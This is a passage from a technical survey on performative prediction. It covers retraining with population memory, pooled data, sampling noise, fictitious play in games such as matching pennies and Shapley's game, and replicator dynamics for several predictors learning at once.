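For example, borrowers who changed their spending to suit last year's credit score start this year with those habits. The goal becomes a stable pair of predictor and distribution, where the predictor is the best response to the distribution and the distribution stays the same while the predictor is in use.

Brown and colleagues let ε bound the response to both inputs, so that changing d by one unit or θ by one unit moves the new distribution by at most ε. They proved that retraining converges to a unique stable pair if

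ε(1 + β/γ) < 1.

Without memory, retraining converges if ρ = εβ/γ is below 1. Their example of how memory changes this is a world in which the outcome is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the previous outcome. Retraining under squared loss sets θ to d, so the next outcome is 1 + 2εd, and the sequence diverges if ε is above one half.

The stricter condition is the original condition applied to the population's eventual response. If a trainer keeps using the same predictor and ε is below 1, the data settles, and changing the predictor by one unit moves the settled data by at most ε/(1 − ε). With this bound as the sensitivity, requiring the feedback ratio to be below 1 gives ε(1 + β/γ) < 1. Memory matters in the example because it makes the population's eventual response larger than its response in one round.

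If memory only delays the response, it can help. In another of their transition rules, a fixed share of the data reflects the newest predictor and the rest carries over from the previous round. Call the share κ. In the loop with a single forecast, retraining then gives

θ_next = (1 − κ)θ + κ(a + bθ),

which is a partial step of size κ. The slow population does what a cautious trainer would have done, and when half the data carries over, even b = −1.5 converges.

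A trainer might instead keep deploying the same predictor until the population has reacted and the data have nearly settled, and only then retrain. Brown and colleagues analyse this as delayed retraining. It needs on the order of log²(1/δ) rounds to come within δ of the stable predictor, compared with log(1/δ) for retraining every round. Their guarantee for delayed retraining also requires weaker feedback than their guarantee for retraining every round.

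For self-negating feedback, waiting can prevent convergence. The table shows the size of the gap after six rounds when κ = 0.5. The initial forecast matches the current average but is one unit from the stable forecast.

| Retraining | b = −1.5 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| every round | 0.0002 | 0.18 |
| every second round | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| every third round | 1.41 | 0.32 |

With b = −1.5, a trainer who retrains every third round responds to a population that has almost fully reacted, and so overshoots as if there were no delay. With b = 0.5, waiting only slows convergence per round, and fewer retrainings are needed because each one closes more of the gap (44% when the trainer waits three rounds, instead of 25%).

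### Groups that hear the news at different times

Brown and colleagues also studied a population of k equal groups. One group reacts to the current predictor, another to the one before it, and so on, the last reacting to the predictor from k − 1 rounds earlier. Their condition on Tr does not hold here, but a separate proof shows that retraining converges whenever ρ is below 1, with the distance shrinking by at least a factor of ρ every k rounds. (The printed theorem gives the rate as k(1 − ρ)^t, which would make stronger feedback converge faster.)

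They simulated three such groups, each a copy of the credit dataset, over 300 rounds. One lender retrained every round, and the other retrained every third round, once all groups had caught up. The lender who waited needed fewer retrainings when ε was 1 or 25, but retraining every round always took less time. Both lenders' accuracy was high long before the weights settled, except at ε = 75, where the waiting lender's accuracy rose much more slowly.

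Groups that learn about the predictor late may lose out temporarily. At ε = 25, over the first ten rounds, the best-informed group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the worst-informed group when the lender retrained every round, and 2.09% more when it waited before retraining. Brown and colleagues had expected waiting to be fairer, but found no clear advantage for either approach. The gap disappeared once the predictor settled.

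### Reusing earlier datasets

A trainer can create a similar delay by keeping old data. Khorsandi and colleagues let the trainer fit each new predictor to a weighted mixture of all datasets so far,

D_t = α₀D(θ₀) + α₁D(θ₁) + … + α_tD(θ_t),

with weights that sum to 1. The stable predictors are the same for every choice of weights, because once the predictor stops changing, all the new datasets are alike.

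Plain retraining can fail to converge once the feedback ratio for neural networks exceeds 1. Training on an even mixture of the last two datasets raises this limit because consecutive mixtures share a dataset, so the training data change less abruptly than the world does. Each change in the predictions is then at most √3/2 times the ratio times the larger of the previous two changes, so the changes shrink to zero if the ratio is below 2/√3, or about 1.155.

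Khorsandi and colleagues also showed that no weighting can guarantee a factor below about 0.42 times the ratio. The best possible factor is somewhere between 0.42 and 0.87 times the ratio, but its exact value is unknown.

In the loop with a single forecast, the gain is much larger, but only when feedback is negative. Training on the last two datasets gives θ_next = a + b(θ + θ_previous)/2, which converges when b is between −2 and 1. With the last τ datasets, the range is −τ to 1. The same formula describes plain retraining with τ groups that react at different times, so late reactions can stabilise a traffic forecast just as old data can. When feedback is positive, old data only slow the loop down. At b = 0.5, using two datasets raises the long-run factor by which the error is multiplied each round from 0.5 to 0.64.

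The simulations are consistent with this. Khorsandi and colleagues measured how much a predictor's loss jumps once people react to it. In the credit simulation, using two datasets nearly halved this jump, and longer windows also damped the swings in the loss. In a second simulation, two ride-hailing firms set prices in 11 parts of Boston, and each firm's demand fell when it raised its price. Longer windows mostly reduced the jumps there too, but did harm in the early rounds, when the old data reflected randomly chosen prices.

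Computing time and memory grow in proportion to the window's length, and long windows can produce worse losses before retraining reaches the same end point. Weighting the whole past equally is a special case. It amounts to a best response to past averages and has its own theory.

### Small samples keep the predictor moving

Except for stochastic gradient descent, the analyses so far assume that the trainer sees the whole distribution in every round. With a finite sample, the best predictor for the sample differs from the best one for the population. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) splits the resulting error into the current round's sampling error and the error carried over from earlier rounds, which altered the data people produced.

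Perdomo and colleagues showed that if ρ is below one half, retraining on samples reaches a small ball around the stable predictor and stays there. But the required sample size grows as 1/(εδ)^m, where δ is the radius of the ball and m is the number of variables per record. With ten features and an outcome, m is 11, so halving the radius takes about 2,000 times as much data.

Kabra and Patel calculated the error exactly for a loop in which only the average outcome responds. Let each round supply N data points with standard deviation σ. The sample average has variance σ²/N, and the loop multiplies the previous error by b, so the variance v of the forecast follows

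v_next = b²v + σ²/N.

The mean squared distance between the forecast and the stable one settles at σ²/(N(1 − b²)), or d times that for d independent forecasts. The forecast therefore keeps fluctuating around the stable one, however many rounds the trainer runs. If σ = 0.5 and N = 100, the typical (root-mean-square) distance is 0.05 without feedback (b = 0), 0.058 at b = 0.5, 0.115 at b = 0.9 and 0.35 at b = 0.99.

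Kabra and Patel correctly call this a failure to converge "even with infinite samples", but at b = 0.5 the fluctuation is only 15% larger than the ordinary error of a sample of 100. The trainer wastes data by discarding each sample after one round.

Increasing the sample size each round would remove the wandering, and they proved that growth as slow as log t is enough. If the sample size must stay fixed, the trainer can use their penalty for moving away from the previous predictor and increase its weight λ by 1 each round. The step size in round t is then 1/t, so the forecast is the plain average of all samples so far. The forecast converges for any b below 1, including values such as −1.5, where plain retraining diverges.

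However, it can be extremely slow, because the starting error fades only as t^(−(1−b)). At b = 0.9, the error takes billions of rounds to fall to a tenth of its initial size. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' greedy schedule avoids this by using larger steps when feedback is stronger, roughly 1/((γ − εβ)t), or 10/t here. Another remedy, from *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), is to retrain as usual during a stabilisation period and then average the later predictors. The table compares the typical distance from the stable forecast when b = 0.9, σ = 0.5, N = 100 and the first forecast is one unit off.

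| Rule | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Latest sample only | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| Average of all samples | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Step size 10/(t + 9) | 0.094 | 0.018 |
| Average of the later half of the forecasts | 0.064 | 0.022 |

For this loop, Kabra and Patel's remedy is worse than doing nothing for any realistic number of rounds. At b = −0.9 the same rule works very well, with a typical distance of 0.003 after 100 rounds. A trainer who doesn't know the sign of the feedback is safer averaging the later forecasts, provided that plain retraining converges.

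### Drift and missing outcomes

Any rule that gives old data lasting weight relies on the world responding in the same way throughout. Suppose that the stable forecast rises by a small fixed amount each round, for reasons unrelated to the predictor, and that b = 0.5. Plain retraining ends up behind by two rounds of drift. The average of all samples is behind by about 67 rounds of drift after 100 rounds, and the gap keeps growing. Lee and Zrnic extended their tracking guarantees to both greedy and lazy gradient steps, but the guarantees are weak for these methods too when jumps are unpredictable.

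Memory and sampling noise are also harder to handle together. Brown and colleagues proved that retraining on samples gets close to a stable pair, but the sample sizes in their proof grow exponentially with the number of variables, as in the original result. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) lists the gap between retraining on samples and retraining on the full population as an unsolved problem for worlds with memory.

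Averaging over many rounds of data reduces noise, but it does not correct the bias from a sample that leaves out the same people every round. A lender, for example, learns whether accepted applicants repay, but not whether rejected applicants would have. Each predictor therefore determines which outcomes are available to train the next one. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on the observed outcomes can mislead the trainer and undermine the guarantee of convergence.

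## Fictitious play, the best response to past averages

A trainer who pools all past data responds to the average of what the world has done so far. Game theorists have studied this rule since 1951, when George Brown proposed fictitious play as a way to compute Nash equilibria. In each round, each player makes the move that would have done best against the other's past moves. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, identify the rule with follow the leader, the method behind pooled retraining. In fictitious play, unlike in pooled retraining, the other side also responds to the record of past moves.

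Let x be the shares in which a player has used each move over t rounds. If the next move is i, the shares become

x_next = (t·x + i)/(t + 1),

where i stands for a share of 1 on that move. An equilibrium may require a player to mix moves at random, and the hope is that these shares converge to the right mixture.

### Matching pennies, round by round

Two players each show a coin. One player, the matcher, wins 1 from the other if the coins agree and loses 1 if they differ. At the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/2.

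Suppose both players start with heads, and a player who faces a tie repeats the last move. In round 2 each has seen one head, so the matcher shows heads and the mismatcher shows tails. The matcher has now seen one of each and repeats heads in round 3. By round 4 the matcher has seen more tails than heads and switches to tails.

| Rounds | Matcher | Mismatcher | Matcher's heads so far | Mismatcher's heads so far |
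|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 2–3 | heads | tails | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 4–7 | tails | tails | 3 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| 8–13 | tails | heads | 3 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| 14–21 | heads | heads | 11 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| 22–31 | heads | tails | 21 of 31 | 15 of 31 |
| 32–43 | tails | tails | 21 of 43 | 15 of 43 |

The moves cycle through the same four combinations forever, and from the second run on, the runs grow by two rounds each time. The averages still settle, because the history grows faster than the runs. The hundredth run lasts 198 rounds but ends in round 9,901, when the matcher's share of heads is about one percentage point from a half.

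### Where the averages reach equilibrium

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The equilibrium gap is the most the first player could earn against the second's average strategy, minus the least the first's average strategy could earn against any strategy of the second. It is zero exactly when the two average strategies form an equilibrium.

Suppose the current best responses are i and j, and both averages move a fraction η of the way towards them. The gap is the difference between two quantities, each of which is multiplied by 1 − η and then increased by η times the payoff from playing i against j. The added terms cancel, so the gap shrinks to 1 − η of its size. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) prove this in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* for any step that leaves i and j best responses. With η = 1/(t + 1), the gap times the number of rounds stays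 constant over such a step.

In matching pennies this product is 6 from round 7 to round 12. It then rises to 8, because the matcher learns one round too late that heads has become the better move. Every switch adds 2 in the same way. After n runs the gap is therefore 2n divided by the number of rounds t, or roughly 2/√t.

Making the rounds infinitely short removes the overshoot. Krishna and Sjöström (1995), in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play*, derive this continuous version, in which the average x moves according to

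dx/dt = (best response − x)/t.

Between switches, x moves in a straight line toward the current best response, and a player switches exactly when indifferent. In zero-sum games the gap then falls as 1/t. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play Algorithm in Repeated Games* (Wu, Mu and Yang, 2024) shows that dropping the division by t gives the best-response dynamics, which follow the same paths at a different speed.

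The proof is much harder when play proceeds in whole rounds, but Robinson showed in 1951 that the averages still approach equilibrium in every finite zero-sum game, from any start and under any rule for ties. If a game has many equilibria, the averages may never settle on one. Suppose the matcher earns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the opponent has a third option that always gives the matcher 1/4. Any share of heads between 25% and 75% is an equilibrium strategy for the matcher. Moon (2026) proved in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* that in games like this one, a player who starts with no record never converges to a single share.

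Fictitious play converges for a different reason in games of identical interest, where both players receive the same payoff. Each step moves the players' average strategies a little towards their best responses. This raises the common payoff by the step size times the total the players could gain by each switching to a best response, apart from an error proportional to the square of the step size. The steps shrink as 1/t, so the errors have a finite sum. If the possible gains stayed above some fixed positive level, the increases in payoff would add up to infinity, which is impossible because the payoff is bounded. Monderer and Shapley proved convergence for these games in 1996.

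Berger added games in which one player has two moves and the other any number, provided no exact ties in the payoffs interfere. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, explain why limiting one player to two moves matters. Almost every path in such a game ends either at a pair of fixed moves or in a cycle of four combinations of moves, like the one in matching pennies, and these cycles lead the averages to equilibrium.

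### How slow it can be

In 1959 Karlin conjectured that the gap in a zero-sum game always falls at least as fast as 1/√t, as it does in matching pennies. Robinson's proof guarantees only a rate of t^(−1/(m+n−2)), where m and n are the numbers of moves available to the two players. If each player has ten moves, halving the gap could take 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) times as many rounds under that bound.

Daskalakis and Pan refuted a strong form of the conjecture in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014). In their game, each player has n moves and one player wants to match the other. The gap can fall as slowly as t^(−1/n), but only if the many ties are broken in the most harmful way. Play in the same game converges at Karlin's rate when ties are broken in a fixed order.

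Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, found a game with ten moves in which the gap falls only as t^(−1/3), although no ties occur after the first round. The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors. In a single copy, the gap times the number of rounds grows like the square root of the time played. The payoffs keep the players in one copy for about t^(2/3) rounds before they move to the next, and the other copies undo the progress made in each. Each visit therefore adds about the square root of its length, t^(1/3), to the product, as if play had just begun. There are about t^(1/3) visits, so the product reaches about t^(2/3), and dividing by t gives a gap of about t^(−1/3).

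In November 2026 Abernethy and colleagues extended this to every rate of the form t^(−1/k). Their games have (k + 1)² − 5 moves, and each contains one copy of the game for the previous k and extra moves that keep resetting it. With 76 moves the rate is t^(−1/8), so reducing the gap to a tenth takes 100 million times as many rounds. The proof, which the computer program Lean has checked, shows that no single exponent covers all zero-sum games. No one has yet determined whether n moves can produce a rate as slow as t^(−1/n) when ties play no part.

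Common interests don't guarantee fast convergence either. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (2023) shows that the time fictitious play needs to converge can grow exponentially with the number of moves in potential games, a class that includes games of identical interest.

Players can close the gap faster by looking ahead. In *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2022) have each player work out the opponent's next move, add it to the record and respond to the updated record. In rock-paper-scissors, the gap then shrinks at the rate 1/t. Markakis and Santorinaios reach the same rate by choosing each step size to make the gap as small as possible, subject to a minimum step. Both methods use the opponent's payoffs, so a trainer would have to know how the public responds before applying either method to it.

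### Shapley's game

Outside these classes, the averages may never settle. Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) gives an example in which each player has three moves. Wu and colleagues write it with the following payoffs, listing the first player's payoff first.

| | Second plays 1 | Second plays 2 | Second plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plays 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First plays 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
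| First plays 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The first player wants to match the second player's move, and the second wants to play the move numbered one higher than the first player's, with 1 coming after 3. In the only equilibrium, both players use each move a third of the time.

If both players start with 1, the second moves to 2, the first follows to 2, the second moves to 3, and play continues this way through a cycle of six combinations. The table shows how many rounds each run lasts if players again break ties by repeating their last move.

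| Lap | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 19 |
| Second | 29 | 44 | 66 | 98 | 145 | 214 |
| Third | 315 | 463 | 680 | 998 | 1,464 | 2,147 |

To see why the runs grow, consider how long the first player keeps playing 2 after the second has gone on to 3. (One-round delays are left out until the end.)

1. The first player switched from 3 to 1 when the second's record held as many 1s as 3s. The run of 1, 1 that followed added only 1s, so the 3s fell behind by the length of that run.
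2. During the run of 1, 2, the 2s caught up with the 1s, and the first player switched to 2.
3. The run of 2, 2 added more 2s, so the 3s fell further behind by the length of that run.
4. In the run of 2, 3, the 3s have to make up both deficits before the first player switches again. This run is therefore as long as the runs of 2, 2 and 1, 1 together.

The same reasoning applies to every run, so each run is as long as the one before it plus the one three places back, plus 3 for the one-round delays (as in 98 = 66 + 29 + 3). The 3 is negligible for long runs, so if each run is r times as long as the last, then r³ = r² + 1 and r ≈ 1.466. A lap of six runs therefore takes about ten times as long as the previous lap.

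Because of this growth, the latest run always makes up about 32% of the entire history, so the averages keep rotating. After the second lap, the first player has used moves 1, 2 and 3 in 12%, 27% and 61% of rounds. Two runs later the shares are 60%, 12% and 27%, and two runs after that, 28%, 60% and 13%. In matching pennies, the latest run's share of the history shrinks to zero, which is why the averages settle there.

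Together, these players score more by cycling than they would at equilibrium. One of them wins a point in every round of the cycle, whereas at equilibrium they would win an average of two points between them every three rounds.

Krishna and Sjöström showed that runs usually grow when players follow a fixed cycle in continuous time. A matrix maps the run lengths of one lap to those of the next, and the product of its nonzero eigenvalues is 1. If both players use at least three moves, then for almost all payoffs these eigenvalues don't all have absolute value 1, so at least one has absolute value greater than 1 and the runs grow exponentially. Cyclic play can therefore converge to an equilibrium with three or more moves per player only for exceptional payoffs, such as those of zero-sum games, or from exceptional starting points.

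Play can also be chaotic. Sparrow, van Strien and Harris (2007), in *Fictitious Play in 3×3 Games*, varied one number in Shapley's payoffs. At a critical value the cycle breaks up into chaos, in which the players switch back and forth between moves a huge number of times, and at another value a different cycle appears. A 2009 sequel with the same main title proves that such behaviour persists under small changes to the payoffs.

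### Which cycles are stable

A cycle matters in practice only if play from a range of starting points ends up in it. Biggar and Papadimitriou found a test for this that works for any number of players. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the game and the length of the cycle.

The test tracks the total payoff that each move would have earned so far. During a run these totals grow at constant rates, and the run ends when a new move overtakes the old one. A matrix therefore turns the totals at the start of a run into those at its end. Multiplying the matrices of all runs gives one matrix M for the whole lap. The cycle is stable if M satisfies two conditions:

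1. One eigenvalue λ is real, greater than 1 and larger in absolute value than all the others, and it has only one independent eigenvector.
2. Totals in the proportions of that eigenvector make the players follow the cycle, spending a positive time on every step.

Repeated laps turn nearby totals towards the eigenvector, so play from nearby starts approaches the same pattern. In Shapley's game, each lap lasts λ times as long as the previous one, where λ is about 9.9. Matching pennies fails the test because each lap returns the totals to the same position relative to each other. Its four-step cycle goes on forever, but each start produces a different version of the cycle.

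The same test works for the replicator dynamic, under which better-than-average moves gradually gain share. Biggar and Papadimitriou proved that a cycle is stable under the replicator dynamic if and only if it is stable under fictitious play. Over long runs, the payoff differences become so large that the replicator dynamic also puts almost all its weight on the best move, and the two rules switch moves at nearly the same times.

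A graph of the game is enough to show that some cycles are stable. The graph has a point for every combination of moves, and an arrow from one point to another wherever a single player could make that change without lowering their own payoff. A cycle is stable if it has more than four steps and no arrow leads out of it. Shapley originally ranked the outcomes strictly, which corresponds to payoffs of 2, 1 and 0 instead of just 1 and 0. With those payoffs, the only profitable change at each of the cycle's six points leads to the next point, so no arrow leads out. The condition depends only on which outcomes players prefer, so the cycle remains stable under any change in the payoffs that keeps the ranking.

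So checking a given cycle is easy, but nobody knows whether there is a fast way to find a stable cycle or to show that a game has none.

### Do random starting points remove the counterexample?

Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, ran fictitious play on Shapley's game with payoffs of 0, 1 and 2. Play did not converge from any start in which both players used a single move, or when the starting record was the equilibrium itself. But of 100,000 runs that started from random pairs of mixtures, 33,403 were at an approximate equilibrium after 100,000 rounds, where neither player could gain more than 0.0001 by deviating. Ganzfried concluded that a few random starts are enough to solve the game.

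The figure of one third is the probability that both players' first responses to the random starting mixtures are the same move, since each of the three moves is equally likely. After relabelling, the game is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 2, the loser gets 1, and both get 0 if they make the same move. Suppose both players first respond with rock. The best reply to rock is paper, to paper scissors, and to scissors rock. The starting mixture counts as only one round of history, which is too little to upset this order. Both players therefore cycle through the three moves in step forever, tying every round, and each player's average converges to one third on each move.

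This convergence depends on both players switching in the same round every time. Suppose they start close to equilibrium and one of them plays paper once where the pattern has rock. The players fall out of step, and the next four runs last about 2, 7, 18 and 47 rounds, regardless of how long they had been in step before the slip. In continuous time they would fall out of step even without a slip, because slightly different records would make them switch at slightly different moments.

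Ganzfried's method therefore works as a way to compute the equilibrium of this game without noise. It does not contradict the finding that the equilibrium is unstable, because the successful runs reach it only by a coincidence of timing that one mistake destroys. As an account of how people or predictors learn, Shapley's counterexample stands. (The players in step also earn nothing in any round, while those on the cycle share 3 points.)

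### The world as the second player

To apply these results to retraining, we can treat it as a game between the trainer and the world. The trainer chooses a predictor and receives minus the loss as its payoff, while the world produces the outcome.

For example, in the loop with a single forecast θ, the trainer's payoff from an outcome y is −(y − θ)². We can treat the world as a second player with payoff −(y − a − bθ)², which it maximises by choosing the average outcome a + bθ. Expanding the squares gives each payoff only one term that involves both choices, 2yθ for the trainer and 2byθ for the world.

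Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play*, point out that multiplying a player's payoff by a positive number, or adding terms the player cannot influence, leaves that player's best responses unchanged. Dividing the world's payoff by the absolute value of b turns its shared term into 2yθ if b is positive and −2yθ if b is negative. The remaining terms can then be adjusted to make the two payoffs equal in the first case and opposite in the second. A world that confirms forecasts is therefore equivalent to a partner with identical interests, and a world that falsifies them is equivalent to an opponent in a zero-sum game.

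This explains why pooling past data rescued the traffic loop but not the credit loop. For positive b the common payoff is

2yθ − θ² − (y² − 2ay)/b.

If b is below 1, this function has a single peak, at the stable forecast. If b is above 1, the stable forecast is a saddle point, with higher payoffs in some directions, and best responses lead away from it. For negative b the zero-sum game has a balanced point at the stable forecast however strong the feedback is. (Robinson's and Monderer and Shapley's theorems assume finitely many moves, so they don't prove this case, but the structure is the same.)

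### Forecasts that must pick a side

Convergence of the averages is less useful when the forecast has to be a definite choice. Suppose a navigation app predicts each morning which of two roads will be jammed. It picks the road that has been jammed more often so far, and drivers avoid the road it has picked more often. This is matching pennies, with the app as the matcher. In the long run the app picks each road half the time and is right half the time, but its errors come in longer and longer streaks. It is wrong on ten consecutive days from day 22, and on 198 consecutive days up to day 9,901.

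If the app can instead announce a probability, it announces the share of past days on which the road was jammed. These forecasts are averages, so they settle, as in the earlier traffic and cutoff examples.

The result can be even worse when people act to confirm forecasts. Suppose a forecaster predicts each day whether depositors will run on a bank, choosing whichever they have done more often. The depositors run if the forecaster has predicted runs more often than calm. Both sides want the forecast to match the outcome. On the first day the forecaster predicts a run and none happens. The next day the forecaster predicts calm, but the depositors respond to the previous day's forecast and run. If both repeat their last move in a tie, they keep switching on the same days and every forecast is wrong. The averages still converge to half and half, which is an equilibrium, as the theorem for identical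 interests implies. If depositors responded to today's forecast instead of the record, every forecast would come true from the first day.

The averages can fail to converge even when both sides want to coordinate, if they value the outcomes differently. *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, by Foster and Young, gives an example in which every matching pair of moves is an equilibrium but fictitious play does not converge. If players eventually forget old moves and occasionally make random ones, they coordinate in the long run.

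Shapley's cycle requires outcomes that respond to a forecast by shifting to the next option, rather than simply confirming or falsifying it. Suppose a retailer stocks whichever of three styles customers have bought most, while fashionable customers want the style that comes next, in a fixed order, after the one the shop has stocked most often. The retailer would follow its customers around the three styles, with each phase lasting nearly 50% longer than the one before. However much sales data the retailer pooled, its forecasts would never settle.

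### Where the analogy fails

Drivers and depositors have aims, but the distribution map may reflect habit, regulation or the mechanics of a ranking algorithm rather than anyone's aims. One can always invent a payoff that makes a given response look optimal, as −(y − a − bθ)² did for the simple loop. With one forecast and a straight-line response, the invented payoff falls into one of the two convergent classes. With many predictions and curved responses, it may fall outside both, and then the theorems about games don't apply to retraining.

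The timing also differs, because in fictitious play both sides respond to averages, whereas under the distribution map the world responds only to the current predictor. So when a trainer pools data, usually only the trainer is playing fictitious play. If the world also responds to past predictors, the result can change completely, as the depositors showed.

Averaging also means different things in the two settings. The average of a player's past moves is a random choice among them, and in a two-player game the opponent's expected payoffs depend only on how often each move is chosen. Averaging the parameters of past predictors produces a new predictor, and the world may respond to it in a new way. If a forecast of 0 attracts all drivers to a road and a forecast of 1 keeps them all away, using each on half the days jams the road half the time. Announcing 0.5 every day might jam it always or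 never, depending on how drivers respond to that forecast.

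## Replicator dynamics and several predictors learning at once

A player using fictitious play switches completely from one move to another, whereas a learner following the replicator dynamic gradually shifts weight towards whatever has been working. In evolutionary game theory, the replicator dynamic also describes competing types in a population. When several predictors follow it to learn about the same outcome, their step size and combined influence determine whether they settle, cycle or become chaotic.

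### The replicator equation

Let x_s be the share of move s, let u_s be the payoff that the move currently earns, and let ū be the average payoff, weighted by the shares. The replicator equation is

dx_s/dt = x_s(u_s − ū).

The bracketed term makes a share grow when its move earns more than average and shrink when it earns less. The factor x_s makes the change proportional to the current share, so a share of zero stays at zero. The changes add up to zero, so the shares still sum to 1.

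Multiplicative weights is the version for learners who move in rounds. With a step size η, each round gives

x_s,next = x_s·e^(ηu_s) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the new shares sum to 1. For a small η, e^(ηu_s) is close to 1 + ηu_s and Z is close to 1 + ηū, so the new share is approximately x_s + ηx_s(u_s − ū). That is the replicator equation followed for a time η. If two moves have shares of 0.2 and 0.8 and payoffs of 1 and 0, a step of 0.1 raises the first share to 0.2165, and the approximation gives 0.2160.

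After many rounds, each move's share is proportional to its starting value times e^(η × the move's total payoff). The rule therefore responds to the same record as fictitious play, but a small lead in total payoff gives a move only a slightly larger share. In Shapley's game, both rules still end up in the same cycle.

A predictor can use the rule to set its weights on different features. Each feature's payoff is then the negative of the slope of the loss with respect to that feature's weight, so weight moves towards the features that would reduce the loss. Machine learning researchers call this exponentiated gradient.

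### Orbits in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a large population plays rock-paper-scissors against itself, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. Let R, P and S be the shares of rock, paper and scissors. One player's gain is another's loss, so the average payoff is always zero, and the replicator equation becomes

dR/dt = R(S − P), dP/dt = P(R − S), dS/dt = S(P − R).

The logarithms of the shares R, P and S change at rates S − P, R − S and P − R, which add up to zero, so the product R·P·S never changes. Its maximum, 1/27, is at the equilibrium of one third each, and each smaller positive value corresponds to a closed loop around that point. A population that starts away from the equilibrium with all three moves present follows one of these loops forever.

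The average over a full loop is nevertheless the equilibrium. After one loop, ln R returns to its starting value, and since it changes at the rate S − P, the averages of S and P must be equal. The same argument for ln P shows that R and S have equal averages, so all three averages are one third.

With steps of a fixed size, the loops no longer close. Each round of multiplicative weights divides the product R·P·S by Z³, where Z is the average of e^(ηu) over the three moves, weighted by their shares. Since e^v is at least 1 + v and the average payoff is zero, Z is at least 1, and it equals 1 only at the equilibrium. Away from the equilibrium, the product therefore falls in every round, and the population spirals outwards. Near the equilibrium, the linearised rule gives the following speeds.

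| Step size η | Rounds per lap | Distance from equilibrium multiplied per lap by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 5.6 |
| 0.1 | 109 | 1.20 |
| 0.01 | 1,088 | 1.02 |

A smaller step delays the spiral but doesn't stop it. The average of the population's past shares behaves much better, because in the long run no move earns more than η/2 per round against it. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) cites a series of results in which averages behave well while play itself diverges, cycles or is chaotic. Well-behaved averages are therefore weak evidence that a learning process has settled.

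### Several agents forecast one outcome

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, applied exponentiated gradient to a world with several predictors. Their example is a market in which hedge funds forecast the same price and move it by trading on their forecasts. Each of n agents predicts an outcome y from features x, using weights θⁱ that are nonnegative and sum to 1. The outcome is

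y = (θ⁰ − λ₁θ¹ − … − λₙθⁿ)·x + noise.

The vector θ⁰ describes the outcome without the agents' influence, and λᵢ is the influence of agent i, such as a fund's capital. Every λᵢ is positive and enters with a minus sign, so the forecasts are self-negating. This fits drivers who avoid a predicted jam better than it fits investors who buy what others expect to rise.

Let L be the total influence, λ₁ + … + λₙ. If we ignore the limits on the weights, agents that fully retrained each round would all adopt θ⁰ minus the weighted sum of their last predictors. This is the same loop as for a single forecast, with a feedback coefficient of −L, and it diverges when L is above 1. Piliouras and Yu's agents instead take exponentiated gradient steps on their squared loss.

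The convergence proof uses a potential function, a single quantity that all agents lower while each pursues its own aim. Let A be the matrix of the features' average products, let c be the vector of the average products of each feature with the outcome when nobody influences it, and let S = λ₁θ¹ + … + λₙθⁿ. The potential is

Φ = SᵀAS + Σ λᵢ(θⁱ)ᵀAθⁱ − 2cᵀS.

The slope of Φ in agent i's weights is 2λᵢ(Aθⁱ + AS − c), which is λᵢ times the slope of that agent's own loss on the current data. When an agent slightly reduces its own loss, it therefore also reduces Φ. If no feature is a combination of the others, Φ is strictly convex and its single minimum is the only stable point.

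Here the stable point is also optimal: it gives the lowest total loss even when the agents' influence on the outcome is counted. All agents predict the same outcome from the same features, so they all use the same weights at the stable point. The slope of the total loss in agent i's weights is then 1 + nλᵢ times the slope of the agent's own loss. Both slopes are zero because the agent's own loss is already minimized, and since the total loss is convex, no other point has a lower total loss. The coin example lacked this equivalence because the forecast changed how variable the outcome was, whereas these agents only shift its average.

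Under the replicator equation, Φ falls at a rate that depends on how much the slopes differ between features, and it stops falling only at a rest point. Some rest points are unstable because a useful feature has zero weight and cannot regain any. An agent that starts with some weight on every feature cannot converge to such a point, because the useful feature's weight would grow as the agent approached it.

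Piliouras and Yu proved that small steps inherit this convergence. For given features and influences, there is a step size below which the agents reach the stable point exactly. Besides the conditions on the features and the starting weights, the theorem assumes that

- the agents' step sizes differ by at most a fixed ratio,
- the rest points are isolated from one another, and
- any feature with zero weight at the stable point would strictly raise the loss if an agent used it.

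### From convergence to chaos

The safe step size depends on the total influence. To see how, take two features and let p be the weight on the first, so that the second has weight 1 − p. If all agents start with the same p and use the same step size, they stay identical, and the update has a simple form in log-odds:

ln(p/(1 − p))_next = ln(p/(1 − p)) − α(p − p*).

The stable weight is p*, and α is proportional to η(1 + L). Each round multiplies a small deviation from p* by 1 − αp*(1 − p*). When this factor is below −1, the agents overshoot p* and end up farther from it than they were before.

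In the simulations, the features are independent with variances of 3 and 7, which gives p* = 0.7 and α = 20η(1 + L). Agents that start near p* approach it only if α is below about 9.5. With a step size of 0.05, α is 1 + L, and the behaviour changes as follows.

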